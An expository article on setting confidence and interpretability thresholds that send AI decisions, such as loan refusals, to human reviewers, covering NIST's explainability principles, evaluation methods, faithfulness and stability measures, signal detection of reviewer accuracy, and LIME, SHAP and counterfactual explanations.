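# Interpretability thresholds for human oversight: explanations and confidence scores as triggers for review

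## What a reviewer sees and when a case is sent to one

An interpretability threshold is a rule that sends some of an AI system's decisions to a person for checking, depending on how confident the system is or how well a person can follow its reasons. Banks use AI systems on credit applications, hospitals on scans and welfare offices on benefit claims, often in numbers too large for staff to check every case. An organisation therefore has to choose which cases a person checks and what that person sees, such as the decision alone or the decision with a confidence score and reasons.

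Suppose a lender's model scores 10,000 loan applications a month and recommends approval or refusal for each, but staff can properly review only 1,500. The model's recommendation stands for the other 8,500. If staff chose their 1,500 at random, they would see about 15% of the model's mistakes, however many it makes. To do better, the lender wants to give them the applications where a mistake is more likely and a second look can correct it. Some mistakes are hard to count even afterwards. The lender will notice a wrong approval when the borrower defaults, but it seldom finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid, because it never made the loan.

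### One application, and the terms it needs

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks to borrow £12,000 and the model recommends refusal. That recommendation is the *output*, meaning the one prediction, decision, recommendation or answer that the system gives for a case. The system also attaches a *confidence score* to the output, a number meant to express how likely the output is to be correct. Here the score is 62%. The lender has to test whether the score is calibrated, meaning that about 62 out of 100 outputs with that score are correct.

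A *review threshold* is the score at which a case goes to a person. The lender has set its threshold at 80%, and the electrician's application scored lower, so it goes to a loan officer. A *trigger* is any condition that sends a case to a person, such as a low score. The lender might also add a rule for very large loans, or for tax returns that conflict with the income on the form. Together, the triggers should select about 1,500 applications a month, which is enough to keep the staff busy without giving them more than they can review.

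The loan officer is the *reviewer*, the person who checks an output and can accept, change or reject it. Her screen shows a *local explanation*, an account of why the system gave this particular output. A short trading history and a high credit card balance counted most against the electrician. She has also read the *global description*, an account of how the system behaves across all cases, including its limits. From it she learned that income and repayment history carry the most weight, and that the developers had few self-employed applicants in their training data. The shortage of self-employed applicants bears directly on the electrician's case, and she could not have learned of it from the local explanation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has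 much the same pair of examples: why one loan application failed, and how a system weighs income and credit history in general.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

Three words recur in this field, and no two bodies seem to use them in the same way. In their draft technical specification on the subject, the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge a "terminological inconsistency". They make "explainability" the umbrella term for whatever lets a particular audience understand why an AI system behaves as it does. Rhys Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, which offers guidance for engineers of safety-critical systems, instead uses "interpretability" to cover both transparent models and after-the-fact explanations.

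Other authors distinguish the terms but define them differently. In the *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. ITI (2022), a technology industry body, assigns the "why" question to explainability instead and notes that people often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. NIST's usage has also changed. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether someone could evaluate compliance from the output, and interpretability to whether the output could serve as the basis of a meaningful decision. In the article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group that appears as Data Privacy Brasil's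 *AI Explainability*, interpretability is the narrower, more technical term and refers to how a model's inputs influence its outputs. A loan officer who needs to know what a refusal means would look under "interpretability" in NIST's framework but under "explainability" in that article.

Here, *interpretability* means how well a given person can understand, for a given task, why the system gives the outputs it does. A proposed definition on the AI Standards Hub, a British site about AI standards, is similar. It defines interpretability as how easily a stakeholder can understand, in a timely manner, the reasons for a system's behaviour and how different inputs could lead to different outcomes. Timeliness matters for a reviewer with a queue. Interpretability in this sense depends on the person and the task as well as the model, so the same credit model may be interpretable to the data scientist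 who built it but opaque to the loan officer who has to overrule it.

*Explainability* is then the system's ability to supply explanations, whether or not a particular reader can use them. *Transparency* is the disclosure of information about the system, such as its training data, purpose and error rates. The lender could publish every line of its model's code without helping the loan officer understand the electrician's case.

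### Three arrangements called "human in the loop"

"Human in the loop" is a similarly loose phrase. It covers at least three ways of working, which make very different demands on staff.

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every output before it takes effect. The lender's staff have 500 hours a month for reviewing, which gives them three minutes for each of 10,000 applications. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, they would probably approve outputs without properly reviewing them. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show that the officers reviewed cases poorly, since they would also agree very often with a system that was very often right. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer failure. Between 2016 and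 2019 it matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but investigators found that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

The lender can instead have its staff review only triggered cases. Each of the 1,500 then gets its full 20 minutes and the other 8,500 get none, so the triggers determine which cases a person reviews. The EDPS describes a welfare system that would alert an official, and hand over the case if necessary, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that systems do this by default. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue because nobody gave it a way to hand over the case. At the lender, somebody has to write the rule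 under which the electrician's 62% stops the refusal from going out.

The remaining arrangement is monitoring with the power to intervene, which some writers call "human on the loop". The model decides all 10,000 applications while a manager watches approval rates, reads a sample of finished files and can suspend the model. This is cheap, but sampling finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, as the EDPS points out, and an applicant whose file nobody samples may never learn of an error. It is also hard to watch a system well when it rarely fails. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983: an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the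 operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

An organisation can mix these. The lender might use 1,400 reviews on triggered applications and 100 on a random sample of the rest, to look for errors that its triggers miss. The threshold matters most in the triggered part, where it determines whether anyone looks at an application before the decision reaches the applicant.

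### NIST's four principles of explainable AI

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), is a widely used starting point for deciding what the system should supply when a case reaches a reviewer. They accept that not every AI system needs to provide explanations. For those that do, they propose four principles: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits.

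*Explanation* requires only that a system deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both. The principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The draft of August 2020 was stricter and required evidence or reasons for all outputs, according to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020). Under the final text, the lender could comply with a document about how its model works in general, without giving the loan officer anything about the electrician.

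*Meaningful* requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. A table of model coefficients might make sense to the lender's data scientists but not to its loan officers. What a person finds meaningful also changes as they gain experience with a system.

*Explanation accuracy*, which many researchers call faithfulness, requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output. Phillips and colleagues separate it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output itself is right. Suppose the model refused the electrician because it misread a change of address as a missed payment. The decision is wrong, but an accurate explanation shows the loan officer the missed payment, and she can check it against the file and reverse the refusal. If the explanation names his credit card balance instead, it sounds reasonable, and she has no reason to look further.

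Accuracy and meaning also conflict. A full account of the model's processing may be too detailed for the officer to use, and a short one leaves things out, so Phillips and colleagues allow the required level of detail to vary with the audience. They apply the same principles to humans and conclude that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable, so the loan officer's stated reasons for overruling the model deserve some scrutiny as well.

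*Knowledge limits* requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. A system can exceed these limits in two ways, which the report illustrates with a program that identifies birds. A user may submit a picture of an apple, which is outside the program's domain, or a picture of a bird too blurred to identify, so that confidence in the most likely answer falls below an internal threshold. For the lender, the apple might be a company's application to a model built for personal loans, and the blurred bird might be an applicant with only a few months of credit history.

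This principle connects explanations with confidence scores. When a system reports that it has reached its limits, the report is a kind of explanation and can also trigger a review. But Phillips and colleagues stop at the point where the system withholds its answer. They leave the organisation that runs it to decide who takes the case next and with what information. The principle matters most for setting a threshold, yet as of 2021 it had the least research behind it. Phillips and colleagues knew of only limited work on developing and evaluating algorithms' knowledge limits, so they reviewed ways of measuring meaningfulness and explanation accuracy but none for knowledge limits.

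### What a threshold has to answer

Even a model that flagged exactly the applications it couldn't assess reliably would give the lender a reason not to use its output, but no assurance that a loan officer would do better. A threshold for review has to account for both how likely the output is to be wrong and whether a reviewer could tell if it was.

The answers can differ. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with a few months of credit history, with 52% confidence. The output may well be wrong, but if the officer has the same thin file, she may be guessing too, and her 20-minute review may not improve the decision. Another applicant's income was entered with an extra zero, and the model approves the loan with 97% confidence. Anyone who compared the form with the payslip would catch the mistake in seconds, but no one will review the case if only those below 80% confidence are sent to an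 officer.

Confidence scores mainly help indicate whether an output is wrong, while explanations mainly help a reviewer recognize the error. If the second file did reach the officer, a local explanation that listed income first would point her to the right line. Most specialists seem to think reviewers need this kind of help. Data Privacy Brasil reports that 77% of a panel of 30 experts rejected the claim that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, though the poll measured opinion, not whether explanations work. The EDPS recommends that systems provide both confidence scores and a clear rationale, but cautions that explanation tools tend to clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, where a reviewer most needs to see them.

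A reviewer also needs to do more than spot the error. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a means of overriding the system, access to the relevant information, the authority to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. Scores and explanations supply only the information. A loan officer who notices the extra zero but expects a reprimand for overruling the model may well let the approval stand.

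## Defining and measuring interpretability for human review

Before the lender can require explanations good enough for review, it must decide who will use them and for what. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present "in understandable terms to a human". For the lender, that human is a loan officer with 20 minutes for the electrician's whole file, so she can't use an explanation that takes an afternoon to work through.

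How interpretable an explanation is depends as much on the reader's task as on the reader. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a meeting of regulators, companies and academics in Singapore, Chen (2024) describes a refused loan applicant who needs to know which factors counted against her so that she can improve her chances next time. A regulator wants evidence that the lender used data lawfully and did not discriminate. Ward notes that developers mostly need the model's overall logic. The loan officer has to decide whether this particular refusal is a mistake. An explanation that helps the applicant may not help the officer make that decision, so a threshold has to specify the reviewer, the task and preferably the time allowed.

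Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask when people need an explanation. Machines sort letters by postal code without one, because people have tested them thoroughly and trust the results. They argue that the need arises from "incompleteness", when designers could not write everything they cared about into the problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which a system can quantify. At the lender, a thin credit file makes an output uncertain, and a confidence score can express that. But suppose the developers trained the model only to predict default, and the lender also objects to refusing people for having moved house often. An explanation that lists house moves would alert the officer to this problem, but a confidence score would not.

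### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do.

In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do the real task. Loan officers would review real applications with and without the explanation, and the lender would count how many wrong outputs the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write for each other. Only this level of evaluation directly establishes whether the explanation helps with the job. It also takes the most expert time, and a result from one lender's officers may not hold at another lender.

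A *human-grounded* evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task. The lender might recruit 500 members of the public, show them short summaries of applications with explanations, and ask what the model will recommend. The larger sample and simpler task make it easier to isolate one factor, such as which format people understand best under time pressure. The study measures comprehension in general but doesn't test whether a trained officer with a full file would overturn the right refusals.

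A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for explanation quality, so a computer can score many explanation methods quickly. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the proxy, and they list the choice of proxies for particular applications as an open problem.

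*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports that researchers in that field rarely run application-grounded evaluations, which test explanations on the real task, because they take so long. The lender can still run the quicker tests first and discard any method whose explanations don't reflect what the model did, before taking up an officer's time. A method that passes still needs to be tested with people.

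### Measures that need no people

A common test of *faithfulness*, which Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy, removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If those features mattered, the output should change a lot.

Suppose the model's score for refusing the electrician is 0.62, and the explanation ranks his short trading history first and his credit card balance second. Removing a feature from a loan application usually means replacing its value with a typical one, such as the median among applicants.

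1. Replace the trading history with the median. The score falls from 0.62 to 0.47.
2. Replace the card balance as well. The score falls to 0.35, a total drop of 0.27.
3. Restore the original application and replace two features chosen at random. Repeat this many times. The average score is 0.57, a drop of 0.05.
4. Subtract the random drop from the drop for the top-ranked features.

With *f*(*x*) for the score on application *x*, and *k* for the number of features removed, the formula is:

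faithfulness = [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k*)] − [*f*(*x*) − average *f*(*x* without *k* random features)]

For the electrician this gives 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22. Suppose another method names his postcode and the loan's purpose, and removing both lowers the score only to 0.60. Its result is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, slightly worse than naming features at random, and an officer who followed it would check the wrong lines of the file. The lender would average the measure over several hundred applications before judging either method.

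One weakness of the test is that replacing values can create an applicant who could not exist, such as one with six years of trading and eight months of tax returns. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's score for him may be unreliable. Another weakness is that features overlap. If the age of the electrician's business bank account carries nearly the same information as his trading history, the score may barely change when the tester removes only one of them, even though the explanation was right. Removing related features together helps, but somebody has to decide which ones are related. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes this kind of measurement as trivial for some explanations but very challenging for those that rank input features, as the lender's do.

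*Stability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when someone recomputes it or barely changes the input. Some methods, including the widely used LIME, rely on random sampling, so two runs on one application can give different reasons. A simple measure compares the top features from each pair of runs:

stability = number of features in both lists ÷ number of features in either list

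Suppose the explanation method is run three times on the electrician's application. The first and third runs list trading history, card balance and income, while the second lists trading history, card balance and loan size. The first and third lists are identical, so that pair scores 1. Each of the other two pairs has two features in common out of four different features, so it scores 0.5. The average of the three scores is 0.67.

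The tester can then raise his income from £31,000 to £31,050. Suppose the refusal score stays at about 0.62 but the new list contains trading history, loan size and postcode. Only one of the five features named across the two lists appears in both, so stability drops to 0.2. An officer should be wary of reasons that change so much over £50. The comparison makes sense only when the score barely changes, because an explanation should change when the model's reasons do. Stability also means little without faithfulness. A method that printed "income, card balance, trading history" for every applicant would have a perfect stability score of 1 but give the officer no information about how the model reached its decisions.

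An explanation's size is the easiest thing to count, in features, rules or words, but counts are hard to compare across formats. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases). A loan officer needs far longer to read six past loan files than six features, although the count is the same. Reading time is probably the better unit for review.

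### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

A tester can ask people to predict the model's behavior. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and say what the model will output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it, such as how far the electrician would have to pay down his credit card. *Error detection* is closer to the reviewer's job. Participants receive outputs, some of them wrong, and the tester counts how many of the errors they correct.

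In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's behavior also notice when it goes wrong. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. They regard interpretability as a property that nobody can set or measure directly. Designers control things like the number of features, and researchers measure what people then do.

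In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Four groups saw predictions from a linear regression model. The predictions were the same for all four groups, but the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. A fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, for each of twelve new ones, participants in the four model groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

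Participants who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at predicting the model's output. They reported slightly more confidence in the model than participants who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, but they didn't follow it any more closely. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where participants with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model itself.

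The last apartments tested whether participants would catch a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was therefore priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's coefficients, including the faulty one, stayed closer to this inflated price than participants who couldn't. For a milder case with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price.

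The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, and seeing the coefficients was no longer a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had overloaded people and distracted them from the odd layout. They also suspected that people who had just simulated the model's high price had anchored on it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the simulation step, and the disadvantage came back, so anchoring on the simulated price can't fully explain it. Some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference among them.

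The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with one kind of model, and an officer who has read thousands of loan files might notice more. Still, the results give the lender a reason to measure error detection directly. They also suggest that a line such as "stated income is ten times the payslip figure" could help more than a longer list of reasons. The visible coefficients helped the researchers work out which apartments the model would misprice, but hindered laypeople checking one apartment at a time.

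### Oversight as signal detection

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every output, so counting caught errors is not enough. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, address this by applying signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. In oversight, the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. The theory separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, her ability to tell bad outputs from good ones, from her *response bias*, her readiness to call an output bad.

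Suppose the lender gives an officer 1,000 applications and has planted errors in 100 of them. She rejects or changes 70 of the 100 wrong outputs, so her *hit rate* is 0.70. She also overturns 90 of the 900 correct ones, a *false-alarm rate* of 0.10. Her sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.806

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The calculation assumes that an officer's suspicion varies from case to case, following one bell curve for correct outputs and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. *d′* is the distance between the peaks of these two curves. When *d′* is zero, the curves coincide and the officer can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

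| Reviewer | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs overturned (of 900) | *d′* | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 70 | 90 | 1.81 | 88% |
| Second officer | 90 | 300 | 1.71 | 69% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The two officers are almost equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the second is much more willing to object. Which of them the lender should prefer depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives the example of a system that flags possible pill-dispensing errors, where a false alarm causes a minor disruption but a miss may send out the wrong pills. The last row of the table shows why plain accuracy can mislead, since somebody who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would score higher than either officer.

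A low *d′* doesn't show what went wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, covers whether the overseer can detect the relevant cues and lists poor attention, motivation or training as possible obstacles. To find the cause, the lender could give the missed cases to a senior underwriter with unlimited time and the same screen. If she misses them too, the screen probably lacks the necessary information. If she finds them, the problem is more likely training or workload.

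At 20 minutes a case, such a test of 1,000 applications would take 333 hours, two-thirds of the lender's monthly reviewing time. Ten officers could review 100 cases each, which would measure the team's hit rate reasonably well but leave only ten planted errors per person. Even with all 100 errors, a measured hit rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The lender also has to know which outputs are wrong, and it seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It should therefore plant errors that officers can confirm from the file, such as a misread payslip, another person's missed payment or a misapplied lending rule, and it must keep the altered outputs from reaching real applicants.

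Unfair outputs are harder to plant. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the tester has to choose one first. The lender could submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but receive different recommendations. An officer who sees only one of them is unlikely to notice the unfairness.

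### How the design of a test changes its result

A study of fraud detection shows how much the conclusions can depend on the set-up. An online merchant's model gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approved transactions below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%), and human analysts reviewed the rest. In an earlier experiment, Jesus and colleagues had tested whether explanations helped three of these analysts. They reported that the model's score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and that explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

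Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They set the share of fraudulent transactions at 15%, the actual rate among reviewed transactions, instead of the 50% used in the earlier study. Analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they did at work. The researchers added two dummy conditions, in which the "explanation" listed random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the timestamp. Each of the seven conditions had 500 transactions.

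They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, which they call percent dollar regret:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from deciding every case correctly

Under their assumptions, blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs the merchant $80 in lost sales and future business. Approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Approving a legitimate one is worth $400, because the customer is likely to come back.

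| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| With random explanation | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant explanation | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% |

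The score alone made analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the money lost. None of the three real explanation methods significantly improved on the score alone, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. Dummy explanations did about as well as the real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the greatest losses. Its difference from the score-only condition wasn't statistically significant, but it shows that higher accuracy can accompany larger losses. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, against 24% with the score alone.

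Amarasinghe and colleagues tested only three analysts, who went through the conditions in sequence and may have learned to ignore the explanations. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, too few to detect a modest improvement in catching them. The study also changed several features of the earlier design at once, so it can't show which change mattered. It weakens the earlier positive result more than it proves that explanations are useless. It also gives the lender good reason to keep a realistic share of errors in the test, weigh mistakes by their cost, and compare the explanation with both a score-only screen and a dummy explanation.

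The score-only comparison is easy to leave out. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen with the help of a model and its explanations. The researchers compared these results only with the anaesthetists' unaided judgement, so nobody can tell whether the predictions or the explanations made the difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation didn't predict success at the real task.

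A more recent planted-error test suggests that the direction of the error matters too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. Every piece came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and the teachers could see which answers were correct. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they believed it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the researchers found no significant difference. Each teacher reviewed only one piece, so the study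 provides little evidence about how people behave over a month of reviewing. But a wrongful loan refusal resembles a harsh mark, and a test that planted only wrongful approvals could miss this kind of deference.

### A sample requirement for the lender

A requirement for the lender might read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

> Loan officers with at least six months' experience assess personal-loan applications that triggered a review, with the confidence score, the local explanation and the applicant's file on screen. As a team, they must catch at least 80% of all planted errors, including at least 75% of wrongful refusals and at least 75% of wrongful approvals. They may overturn no more than 5% of correct outputs and take no more than 20 minutes per case on average. They must also catch more errors with the explanation than with the score alone or with a dummy explanation. The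 lender repeats the test after every major change to the model or the screen.

The limit on false alarms looks strict, but there is a reason for it. Let *e* be the share of outputs in the review queue that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Review removes *e* × *H* of the errors and introduces (1 − *e*) × *F* new ones. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, review reduces the total only when:

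*e* > *F* ÷ (*H* + *F*)

With 80% hits and 5% false alarms, the break-even point is 5.9%. Suppose the triggers work well and 300 of the month's 1,500 reviewed outputs are wrong. The officers catch 240 of these and overturn 60 correct outputs, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 300 to 120. If the triggers are poor and only 75 of the reviewed outputs are wrong, the officers catch 60 but overturn about 71 correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 75 to 86. The first officer in the earlier test had a break-even point of 12.5%, which is why she did worse than blind acceptance in a queue with 10% errors. If missing an error does three times as much harm as overturning a correct output, the break-even point in the requirement falls to about 2%.

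A checklist would be far cheaper. In their paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues imagine one that covers whether overseers have had training, whether they know about their tendency to overtrust AI, and whether there is a stop button. The lender could tick every box even if its officers caught no errors. Empirical tests avoid that problem, but they require specialist skills, their results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a test where the checklist gives no clear answer. In 2025 they could not yet point to a concrete standard for effective oversight. Standards bodies were still drafting theirs, including ISO/IEC CD 42105, so for now a lender would have to defend its own figures.

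### Two objections to a numerical requirement

The apartment experiments support the objection that no single number captures interpretability. Seeing a two-feature model's coefficients made people better at predicting its output, but seeing coefficients made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. Averaging the two measures would have hidden this problem. The lender's requirement sets separate limits instead of an overall score, so a good result on one measure can't offset a failure on another. Officers might meet every limit with an explanation that a refused applicant couldn't follow, so the lender would need a different test for explanations given to applicants.

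The other worry, which seems harder to answer, is that people will game whatever the lender measures. Officers may learn that planted errors usually involve an extra zero and look for little else. Managers may plant easy errors. Developers can tune an explanation method to do well on the feature-removal test without making it more useful to officers. The lender can make this harder by having someone outside the development team choose the errors, draw them from real past mistakes and keep changing them. The cap on false alarms stops officers from passing by objecting to everything, and the dummy explanation helps expose a method that looks reassuring but adds nothing. None of this protects against kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. To find those, the lender has to check complaints, defaults and a random sample of files that did not trigger review, and add what it finds to the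 next test.

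## Local explanations and global descriptions compared

The lender's tests compare explanations by how many planted errors they help officers catch, so the result will depend on which errors the lender plants. An error might affect one case, such as somebody else's missed payment on an applicant's file, or many, such as a penalty that the model applies to everyone who lives in a postcode. A local explanation gives an officer a fair chance of finding the missed payment but little chance of recognising the postcode penalty as a pattern. Roughly the reverse is true of a global description.

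### LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

For example, a lender might use a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and refuse anyone above 18%. If the average estimate is 12% and a teaching assistant's is 31%, the lender refuses her application.

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around her application. The software makes several thousand copies of the application with small changes, such as slightly more debt or a few months less in the job. It runs the lender's model on every copy and fits a linear regression to the results, usually giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. For example, one coefficient might mean that each extra percentage point of debt relative to income adds 0.6 points of predicted risk.

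Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure how well such a formula fits by averaging the squared differences between its predictions and the model's across the copies. Someone must also choose how far the copies may differ from the original. If the range is wide, the straight line misses bends in the model's behaviour, while a narrow range covers only changes too small to matter to a loan officer.

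*SHAP* divides the gap between her 31% and the average 12% among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and split a team's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with none of her details, when the prediction is simply the average. It then adds her details one at a time, filling in the missing ones with other applicants' values and averaging, and records how far each addition moves the prediction. The size of the move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. To keep the sum short, assume that only three features matter for her:

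| Order in which her details are added | Missed payment | Debt to income | Length of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, debt, employment | +8 | +12 | −1 |
| Payment, employment, debt | +8 | +12 | −1 |
| Employment, payment, debt | +8 | +12 | −1 |
| Debt, payment, employment | +14 | +6 | −1 |
| Debt, employment, payment | +14 | +6 | −1 |
| Employment, debt, payment | +14 | +6 | −1 |
| **Average** | **+11** | **+9** | **−1** |

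The missed payment adds 8 points if it comes before her debt and 14 if it comes after, because this model treats a missed payment as more serious when debts are high. The averages account for the whole gap: 12 + 11 + 9 − 1 = 31. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

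contribution of feature *j* = sum over all sets *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any set of features other than *j*, |*S*| is its size, and *d* is the total number of features. The term *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* have her values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With 20 features, there are more than half a million such sets for each feature, so software usually approximates the sum or exploits the model's structure.

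A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to the application that would flip the output, such as a debt-to-income ratio of 24% instead of 41%. Finding the smallest change requires a way to compare unlike changes, such as £2,000 less debt and another year in the same job. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) question whether anyone can sensibly define such a comparison.

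A single refusal also has many true counterfactuals. Those that would help the teaching assistant get a loan next time change something within her control, while those that would reveal discrimination change only her race or sex. Checking for discrimination can take many queries. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview as a white man, although changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations to try.

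### Describing the whole model

If a model is small enough to read, the model itself is the most direct global description. A scorecard that adds points for a missed payment and subtracts points for each year in a job can fit on one page. Larger models need a summary, and the usual summaries all leave something out.

*Permutation importance* shows how much the model relies on a feature. An analyst shuffles one column of the data, such as postcode, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 monthly applicants live in the penalised postcode, where the model adds 4 points to everyone's risk, and the model treats all other postcodes alike. Shuffling would barely affect overall accuracy, because 97% of applicants live elsewhere. Postcode might rank fourteenth out of 20 features, which would give the analyst little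 reason to examine it further.

*Partial dependence* shows the direction and size of a feature's effect. The analyst gives every applicant the same postcode, leaves the rest of each application unchanged, and averages the predictions:

partial dependence at value *z* = average over all applicants of *f*(*z*, the applicant's other features)

Repeating this for each postcode would give about 16% for the penalised one and 12% for the others, so the penalty would stand out. Averages can hide effects that cancel, for example if a postcode raised the predicted risk for renters and lowered it for owners. Plotting a separate line for each applicant helps reveal these effects.

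A *surrogate tree* is a small decision tree that the analyst trains to imitate the model's outputs. An officer can read its approximate rules in a minute or two. But even if the tree agrees with the model on 94% of applications, it may leave out the postcode penalty, which could affect only the other 6%.

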